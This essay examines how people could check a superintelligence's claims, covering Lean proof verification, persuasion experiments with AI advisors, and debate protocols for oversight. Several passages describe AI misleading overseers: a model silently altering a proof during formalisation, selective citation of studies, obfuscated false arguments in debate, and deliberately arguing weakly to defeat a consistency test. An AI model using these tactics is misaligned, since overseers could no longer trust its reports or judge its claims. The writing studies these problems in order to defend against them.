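No single calculation can settle the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because it concerns infinitely many formulas. A superintelligence that denies it therefore has to supply a proof. If the proof is too long for people to read, a proof assistant can check it.

Lean, the proof assistant that most of these AI projects use, works in two stages. A large program translates what a person or an AI model has written, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the result and rejects any step that breaks the rules. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the two stages to preparing and auditing a company's accounts. The kernel's check does not require understanding what the proof is about, just as an auditor needs to know only whether the figures add up.

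Kernels can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers described one that could have let a false proof through. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

The kernel does not check whether the axioms are true. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that users can add any axiom, including a false one, or skip a step by writing "sorry". A command lists everything that a proof assumes, and a complete proof should use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. An intuitionist would still reject many proofs that depend on one of these, a form of the axiom of choice, because Lean's library uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false. But both sides can use the list to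 see exactly which assumptions they disagree about.

People must also judge whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean that refers to natural numbers can look right but be false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3.

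A Lean expert would spot that mistake at once, but some statements are much longer. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. To be sure what Axiom's system has proved, somebody would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. This is good evidence that the definitions didn't leave a group out of the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would pass. But a proof would still pass if a faulty definition had let in too many groups, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

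In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn that a rushed attempt to put the whole subject into formal language would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Unchecked definitions could do such damage, since later proofs would depend on them.

### A fully checked case

The Riemann Hypothesis was much easier to check in this respect, because experts had already put a one-line statement of it into Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before anyone had a proof. On November 21, 2026, a day after Levent Alpöge released his Lean code, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They had gone through four tests that Buzzard proposed nine days earlier:

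- Is the formal statement the right one? They used the version in Mathlib.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- Does it prove that statement, and not one that merely resembles it? Two independent programs compared them and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? Several independent checkers accepted it, and two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

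The communities also checked a plain export of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere, a sensible precaution with an untrusted author. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran some of the checks, put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero, according to Xataka. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

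Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. People now believe the hypothesis without seeing why it is true, but they are relying on a simple program that they can test on other proofs, not on Claude's honesty. This seems close enough to settling by argument, though it settles only whether the claim is true. James Maynard of Oxford, who was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, said, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

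### Kepler's oranges and Mochizuki's copies

Human mathematicians produced proofs that nobody could check long before AI models did. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It combined a long text with computer calculations far too large to repeat by hand. After four years, a panel of twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* said it was "99% sure" the proof was correct. They had found no fatal error, but they could not certify every calculation and had run out of energy.

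Hales responded by setting out to translate the whole proof into formal language. He announced the project, called Flyspeck, in January 2003, and he and about twenty collaborators finished it in August 2014. While working on it, they published a list of errors in the original, none of which invalidated the proof. Nobody has had a serious reason to doubt the result since.

The dispute over the abc conjecture went differently. The conjecture is, roughly, that when whole numbers with no common factor satisfy a + b = c, the product of the different primes that divide any of them is seldom much smaller than c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof in four papers totaling more than 500 pages, built on a theory of his own that hardly anyone else understood.

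Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading experts in related fields, went to Kyoto in March 2018 and discussed the proof with Mochizuki for a week. They concluded that it fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki's method uses many copies of the same mathematical objects, and they argued that the inequality he needs does not follow once one keeps consistent track of how the copies are related. Mochizuki replied that they had confused copies that his theory keeps distinct. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but this did not persuade the critics. In 2025 Mochizuki himself endorsed trying to formalise the theory in Lean.

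These mathematicians are about as well placed to settle a dispute by argument as any humans could be. They accept the same rules of proof, agree on which step is in question, and had a week together to discuss it. But they lacked a version of that step explicit enough for the rules to apply without anyone's judgement. A superintelligence could easily end up telling its critics, as Mochizuki did, that they have not understood the theory. An author can give that reply whether the proof is sound or broken, so it should carry little weight. A complete formal proof would make the reply unnecessary, because the critics could check the result without understanding the theory. If an attempt to formalise the proof got stuck at Corollary 3.12, that would count against the proof, though not decisively, since the people formalising it might have missed a way to fill the gap.

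### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI cautioned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean version. If one had, and it had followed the same argument, it would have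 exposed the wrong sign.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. It would help just as much to know how often OpenAI tried to formalise a written proof and found it was wrong, because readers could then estimate how many of the unformalised proofs are wrong.

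Even when a manuscript comes with Lean code, the code may not prove its main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that come with such code, and in about 38 of these cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "with Lean proof" beside the title could easily be misled.

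Outside confirmation has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts that touch on his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, one of which had a formal proof. In mid-November he wrote that for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet run all four tests, though he had no reason to expect failures. Running a checker on a typical paper takes hours at most, but finding an expert to read the statement and confirm that it is the right one takes much longer. An AI model can also produce theorems faster than such experts can read them.

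### Proving the wrong thing

OpenAI's best-known result raises a subtler version of the same problem. On September 8, the company announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Three days later, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians interviewed later that month believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it.

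The mismatch between the Lean code and the paper, found by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), is the lesser worry here. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives and the Lean code needs five, which makes the formal result weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The team's report, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, uses a simple example to show how this can happen. The team gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to put this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and produced a correct proof.

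A Lean proof can be valid even when the written proof beside it is wrong. This does no harm to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes it. But it matters to mathematicians trying to learn from the paper, who may spend months on an argument that nobody has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like Turing's theorem, this result concerns every possible case at once, but a reader unsure what a particular sentence means can usually ask its author.

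The greater worry is that the theorem may not answer the question people cared about. The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived force. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that OpenAI had answered the Clay Institute's question, but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Blaming the AI for this would be unfair, because two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing the approach with a force. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blow-up without any force,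 but they have not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

Something similar happened with Yang–Mills theory. On November 10 the committee of five physicists said it was satisfied that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes that the theory exists. The physicists published about a million lines of code but still withheld the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless further results accompany it. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, calls the proof a "very important milestone". Woit does not dispute that the formal theorem is true, but he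 objects to what OpenAI said it had proved. Readers can judge OpenAI's claim only by comparing the announcement with the problem description and the theorem.

A superintelligence that aims to please us or to win the argument may prove something slightly different from what we asked. We would be much more likely to notice if we wrote the formal statement ourselves before it began the proof, as Mathlib's editors did with the Riemann Hypothesis.

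### Outside mathematics

Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, so no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain, but experiments can often test it. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain decades before John Vane explained how in 1971. In the dispute about the medicine, we don't need to follow the superintelligence's account of how the drug works, because we can give it to patients chosen by coin toss and count the survivors in each group. The coin toss prevents anyone, however clever, from putting the healthier patients in one group, much as it protects the colour-blind judge.

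In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model to identify a person's sex from photographs of the back of the eye. Eye doctors could see no difference between men's and women's photographs, but they could check the model's answers against the patients' records. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, the model could nearly always tell which was which. A superintelligence could give people reason to believe it in the same way, by recording many surprising predictions before anyone knows the outcomes.

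An experiment settles less than a proof does, because its result is only probable and it tests a theory's predictions without testing everything the theory contains. Fresnel's wave theory of light correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a shadow, but observing the spot did not reveal that the theory was wrong to assume an ether. For a claim about why a particular war broke out, there may be nothing we can repeat and no new prediction to test.

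Checking the argument is even harder for the parent at the lake. A superintelligence could write its case in Lean, starting from the premise that whose child someone is makes no moral difference, and Lean's kernel would quickly confirm that the conclusion follows. But anyone who thinks parents may save their own child would reject the premise. The superintelligence could also predict that most of us will agree with it after five years of careful thought. If that came true, we would learn only that it can foresee what will persuade us, since a bad but persuasive argument would pass the same test.

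## One AI arguing for a claim that cannot be checked

Suppose a superintelligence sets out its case that the parent at the lake must save the two strangers' children. We read it, can't find a mistake, and come away convinced. No proof assistant can confirm its premises and no trial can test its conclusion, so our only new evidence is that the argument convinced us. Researchers call this set-up consultancy: one AI argues for one answer before a human or weaker AI judge. (They also use it as the comparison in experiments on debate.)

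### What being convinced is worth

By Bayes' theorem, a convincing argument multiplies the odds that a claim is true by:

P(convincing | claim true) / P(convincing | claim false)

An advocate has a truth advantage if it is more likely to convince us when the claim it defends is true than when the claim is false. The ratio of the first chance to the second is then greater than 1.

Suppose we start out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an ordinary advocate convinces us of 60% of the true claims it defends and 20% of the false ones. This advocate is three times as likely to convince us of a true claim as a false one, so a convincing case from it raises our belief to 75%. A far more skilful advocate convinces us of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. It is only about 1.06 times as likely to convince us of a true claim, so a convincing case from it raises our belief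 to about 51%.

The second advocate convinces us of true claims more often than the first does, but we learn almost nothing when it succeeds, because it also convinces us of 90% of the false claims it argues for. Even if it never failed with a true claim, our belief after it succeeded would stay below 53%. We would learn more if it failed. Our belief should fall to 33% when either advocate fails to convince us, but the second fails less than 8% of the time.

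To tell which kind of advocate we are facing, we need to know how often false arguments from the same source have convinced people like us, because we can't tell from how convincing the argument feels.

### Who chose the side and the facts

In most experiments on persuasion, the researchers tell the advocate which side to take. If they decide by tossing a coin, the side the advocate takes is no evidence of which side is right, and we can judge only by the argument. When a superintelligence volunteers its opinion, its choice of side can be evidence too. Suppose it is right on 90% of questions of this kind and argues only for what it believes. Starting from even odds, we should be 90% sure of its claim before reading the argument. If it is also the skilful advocate described above, being convinced by the argument should raise this only to 90.5%.

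Nearly all of that confidence comes from deferring to the AI, and it depends on the AI having chosen its side honestly. If a drug company has ordered its AI to defend the company's drug, the AI will do so whether or not the drug works.

An honest-sounding advocate can also mislead us without saying anything false. Suppose researchers have done twenty small studies of the drug, each with an 80% chance of favouring the drug if it works and a 50% chance if it does nothing. The AI accurately describes eight of these studies, and all eight favour the drug. Starting from even odds, what we should believe depends on how it picked them:

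- If it picked eight studies at random, we should be 98% sure that the drug works.
- If it had room for eight and picked only from the favourable ones, we have learned just that at least eight of the twenty were favourable. There is an 87% chance of that even if the drug does nothing, so our belief should rise only to 54%.
- If it described every favourable study, the other twelve were unfavourable, and the chance that the drug works is less than 0.1%.

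A fact-checker would find no errors in what the AI said in any of the three cases. We could protect ourselves by demanding a list of every study of the drug, but nobody could list every consideration that bears on why a war broke out or what parents owe their children. A superintelligence that has read everything also has far more than twenty items to choose from.

### Refusing to be convinced

The blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes meeting people who could convince him of almost anything. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory, *Ages in Chaos*, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so convincing that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The rebuttals to the rebuttals seemed obviously correct too. He broke this cycle by reading other cranks. Several were almost as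 persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, the story of Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe. If somebody offers him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from what they describe, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning, because if false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and he should keep his prior.

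We could turn Alexander's discovery into a test by asking the superintelligence to argue for three incompatible answers and counting how many of its arguments convince us. If all three do, we have been convinced of at least two falsehoods, and we should give little weight to any of the arguments. The superintelligence could defeat this test by deliberately arguing badly for the answers it doesn't want us to accept.

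One objection to Alexander's policy is that some of the arguments he ignores will be right. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, a judge who ignores every argument will be right half the time. If he instead believes the ordinary advocate's claim whenever the argument convinces him, and rejects it otherwise, he will be right 70% of the time. If he does the same with the skilful advocate, he will be right only 52.5% of the time. Ignoring arguments therefore lowers his accuracy by 20 percentage points with the ordinary advocate, but by only 2.5 with the skilful one.

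Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. People who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, he writes, but only they can find out that something basic is wrong. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and ignores arguments mainly in fields where he knows little and bad arguments are notoriously convincing.

Alexander can sensibly ignore arguments about the Bronze Age, because archaeologists can judge them. There may be no humans who can judge a superintelligence's arguments. The best moral philosophers might be in the position Alexander was in with Velikovsky, and if they all stopped listening, we would keep whatever moral mistakes we have now.

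### Why AI models persuade people

AI models are already more persuasive in writing than some very good human advocates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could earn bonuses. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters.

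The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for about eight hours of coaching. A tool showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to writing about as much and as fast as a human debater, roughly 55 words every minute and a half. Without this limit, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time and replied in under a second.

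The AI's advantage therefore probably came from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Across all conditions, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views, and the number of accurate claims predicted this less well. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they felt the partner had lied or made things up.

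Policy proposals have no answer that can be checked, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the AI was more persuasive when it was right. The results do suggest that much of the agreement was shallow. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make AI more persuasive, using 19 models, 76,977 people and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make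 them less accurate. A superintelligence might avoid this trade-off because it would know more true facts, but it could still present them selectively.

Responding to facts can also lead people towards the truth. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and let the AI supply only facts and counterarguments, it did about as well, lowering belief by about 12 points. It did much worse when they told it to persuade without evidence. Halving the conversations' length made no detectable difference, though the AI still made about two thirds as many claims in the shorter ones. But other research, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, has found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

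### Whether the truth has an advantage

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure a truth advantage. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question. During the quiz, a human or an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to persuade them by chat to give an assigned answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money when quiz takers gave the assigned answer. With the AI, people gave the assigned answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%.

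These figures overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because they include people who would have given the assigned answer anyway. If 70% of people would have answered correctly on their own, a persuader who said nothing would score 70% when assigned right answers and 30% when assigned wrong ones. On that assumption, Claude added about 19 points when it argued for the right answer and about 16 when it argued for the wrong one.

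*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring how often an advisor persuaded people who had disagreed with it. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The researchers told the advisor which answer to defend. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, the advisor always opposed the participant's answer and was right about half the time.

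The table gives the results for human and AI advisors in that experiment, then estimates for AI advisors from all four experiments combined. The last column applies the likelihood ratio, assuming the participant's original answer was as likely to be right as wrong.

| Advisor | Won people over when right | Won people over when wrong | Chance that the new answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 66% |
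| AI | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| AI, with people 50% sure of their answer | 83% | 82% | 50% |
| AI, with people 90% sure of their answer | 77% | 60% | 56% |

The AI was somewhat better than the humans at defending right answers and much better at defending wrong ones, so being persuaded by it was weaker evidence that its answer was right. The difference between the human and AI truth advantages could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern of the two invented advocates above. Jones and colleagues point to an earlier study of consultancy (Khan and others, 2024) in which the truth advantage also shrank as the advocates became more skilful.

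The AI's truth advantage was about one percentage point among people who were only 50% sure of their answer and about 17 points among people who were 90% sure, presumably because the surer people more often knew something that conflicted with a false argument. But confidence was a weak guide to who was right, since people who were at least 90% sure of an answer were wrong 45% of the time.

Even confident people who were right often gave in. In the third experiment, participants were on average 95% sure of a correct answer, and the AI argued against it. Among those who had received no feedback on their earlier answers, the AI talked 48% out of the correct answer if it had defended the wrong one in all four previous conversations, and 38% if it had been right all four times. That gap may be chance. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation did become warier of an AI that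 had been wrong. Across the whole experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people, compared with 17% for a bare message naming the wrong answer, so the arguments themselves had a considerable effect.

Some false claims are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, which is easy to check by counting back one day. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, AI advisors conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a falsehood and in only one of 1,467 when defending the truth. But GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining questions too.

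Most participants were students. Each conversation lasted at most five minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Experts with months to think would surely do better against the same AI. But knowledge of the subject may help less than expected, because people who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

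### A sincere superintelligence that is wrong

In these experiments the AI defended false answers because the researchers told it to. A well-meaning superintelligence would argue only for what it believed, but it could still be wrong. If it were also extremely persuasive, it could talk humanity into a permanent mistake.

Sincerity might even make a false argument harder to resist. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, human advisors defending a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had chosen that answer earlier, and 26% if they had chosen the true one. The samples are small, so the difference may not be reliable. For the AI advisors, Jones and colleagues could not separate the effect of truth from that of sincerity, because the true answer was always the one the AI would have given if asked neutrally. The AI's advantage in arguing for true answers may therefore be an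 advantage in arguing for whatever it believes. If so, the AI would argue better for the false answer on questions it gets wrong. On those questions the ratio would be below 1, and being convinced would be a reason to doubt the claim.

Ordinary training could produce an AI that argues persuasively for mistaken philosophical claims. Suppose a developer tries to make an AI better at philosophy by having professional philosophers rate its arguments and training it to get high ratings. The AI will learn to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, and these will be correct only as far as philosophers can tell correct arguments from incorrect ones.

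Even fairly good judges might reward mostly bad arguments. Say the AI writes 1,000 arguments, of which only 10 are sound, and the philosophers approve 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. They will approve 6 sound arguments and 198 unsound ones, so 97% of the arguments the training rewards will be unsound. As the AI gets better at winning approval, the philosophers will probably approve more than 20% of the unsound ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues selected replies in a similar way, without rewarding them for being true. They trained a model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would most change a listener's mind, and had the AI send that one.

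Economists might also give high ratings to a bad policy that looks good, but they may eventually see their mistake in unemployment or inflation figures. Philosophers who rate arguments about the parent at the lake have no such evidence to show them when they are wrong.

Developers could try to separate correctness from persuasiveness by training the AI on questions with provable answers and penalising it, instead of rewarding it, whenever it convinced a rater of something provably false. They would hope that it became generally reluctant to make false claims convincing, including in philosophy. But it might learn only to avoid convincing people of falsehoods that somebody can prove false. The training would reward both behaviours equally, and developers could not tell from the AI's arguments about the parent which one it had learned.

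## Two AIs arguing before a human judge

In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and whichever convinces a human judge wins. A single AI defending a drug can describe the eight studies that favour it and leave out the twelve that don't. A second AI that knows the literature equally well, and is rewarded for winning the argument against the drug, would bring up the twelve. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer unaided. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would give the debater on the true side an advantage even against a very skilful opponent.

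The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's case. The other defends that step with several smaller claims, the attacker picks the weakest of those, and so on until only one small claim is in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI has written a long change to a program, and the other says a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second picks one step, where the function calls a library of ready-made code, and says the library behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed. The judge looks up the version number and can name the winner without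 reading the program.

The beginner at the chessboard could use the same method. If one grandmaster says that White's retreat loses and the other denies it, they can play on from that position until checkmate, which the beginner will recognise. If both play perfectly, the result of one game will show who was right. If they don't, the better player may win from the worse position.

Irving and his co-authors used a simple program as the judge in their first experiment. It had to name a handwritten digit after seeing only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

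### What unlimited debaters could show

Irving and his co-authors also proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the same large set he could settle by questioning a single untrusted prover. But the single-prover approach requires turning the question into arithmetic, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether a study's method is sound. Debate needs only the judge's answers to small questions, so an argument can include steps that depend on human judgement.

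The judge also needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a calculation of about a million steps, each of which combines two earlier values. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or gives the position of a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads 20 binary digits to learn which step Bob means, since 2^20 is about a million. He then reads Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it, one digit each, for a total of 23 digits. For a calculation of a billion steps, he would need to read 33.

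The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In a debate over a PSPACE problem, finding the right move at each stage can be as hard as solving the whole problem, which may be beyond any physical computer. A superintelligence would debate far better than any human, but its computing power would still be limited.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, the AI researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limits with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many hard steps that nobody can find the faulty one in reasonable time. Mersenne's number, 2^67 − 1, is a convenient example. Lucas proved that it isn't prime without finding its factors, so a debater could know that an argument for its being prime was false without knowing which step was wrong.

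Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about 12.1 billion. She divides that range into 1,215 blocks of 10 million numbers and claims, for each block, that it contains no such factor. Together these 1,215 claims would prove her case, but the twentieth, and only the twentieth, is false, because that block contains 193,707,721. Bob has read Lucas, so he knows that one of the claims must be false, but he doesn't know which. If he has to name it, he has one chance in 1,215 of being right. If he is wrong, Alice can truthfully defend the claim he named and win.

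Alice may not know where the factor is either, in which case questioning her won't reveal it. Bob could instead present Lucas's proof, which would work here because the judge could check the calculation. But if Bob's case also depended on a great many hard steps, the judge would have two arguments with no known fault in either.

Changing who wins a stalemate doesn't solve the problem. Alice can win with false claims if she wins whenever Bob fails to find the flaw, but true claims with hard proofs lose if Bob wins whenever the steps are too hard to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, which suggests that training could easily lead debaters to use it.

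One fix, published in 2024, requires Alice to write out her complete argument, broken down into claims a human could judge. In the software example, she would have to document how every piece of the code works and why. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. But debate was attractive because debaters only had to produce the part of the argument under attack.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

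Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, makes Bob's task easier:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low.
4. They continue in the same way with that claim until the judge can decide it.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. With Mersenne's number, he can say that each block has a 1,214 in 1,215 chance of containing no factor. Alice then has to point to a block where he is clearly wrong, which she can't do because she doesn't know where the factor is. If neither debater can locate an error, Bob wins.

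The protocol would be unfair to an honest Alice if Bob could always defeat her by doubting each smaller claim a little. The rules therefore protect her only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on her conclusion. The argument about Mersenne's number is very unstable, because lowering each probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to allow for one factor, which would make the conclusion false. Someone who defended a real prime with the same kind of list would also lose, and would have to find a more stable argument. For some true claims, a debater may be able to find only unstable arguments. The protocol rejects those claims because it can't distinguish them from false claims supported by arguments with the same structure.

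The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. An honest Bob can win with about as much computing effort as Alice, but his strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. Errors are still possible on a small share of questions, and a superintelligence's claims about morality or its own safety might be among them.

The main theorem was wrong for about a year because the paper's first version defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and joined the paper for its July 2026 version.

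### Alice's sixty-six papers

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. In their main example, Alice has done a social science project and says one of her statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support her. If most of the papers don't support her, then at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4. He doesn't need to know anything about the papers beforehand.

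Suppose instead that Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers. A single mistake would now overturn her majority, so Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1/50. The rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) allow Bob to object that her case is too fragile. She then loses at once, even if all 50 papers do support her.

Computer scientists measure this fragility by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob decides how likely he is to check each of Alice's smaller claims. If her mistakes are enough to overturn her conclusion, he can guarantee at best a 1/ρ chance of finding one, whichever claims are wrong.

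| Alice's case | Mistakes needed to overturn it | Chance that one check finds a mistake | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support her | 17 | at least 26% | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support her | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |
| A proof whose 99 steps must all be right | 1 | at least 1% | 99 |

Whether a paper is correct may itself be too large a question for the judge. Alice can split it into 99 smaller claims, then split each of those again. After three rounds there are 99^3 = 970,299 small claims. Bob makes one random choice in each round. If the paper is wrong, each choice has at least a 1/4 chance of leading him to another false claim, so he has at least a 1/4^3, or 1/64, chance of ending at a small claim that is false.

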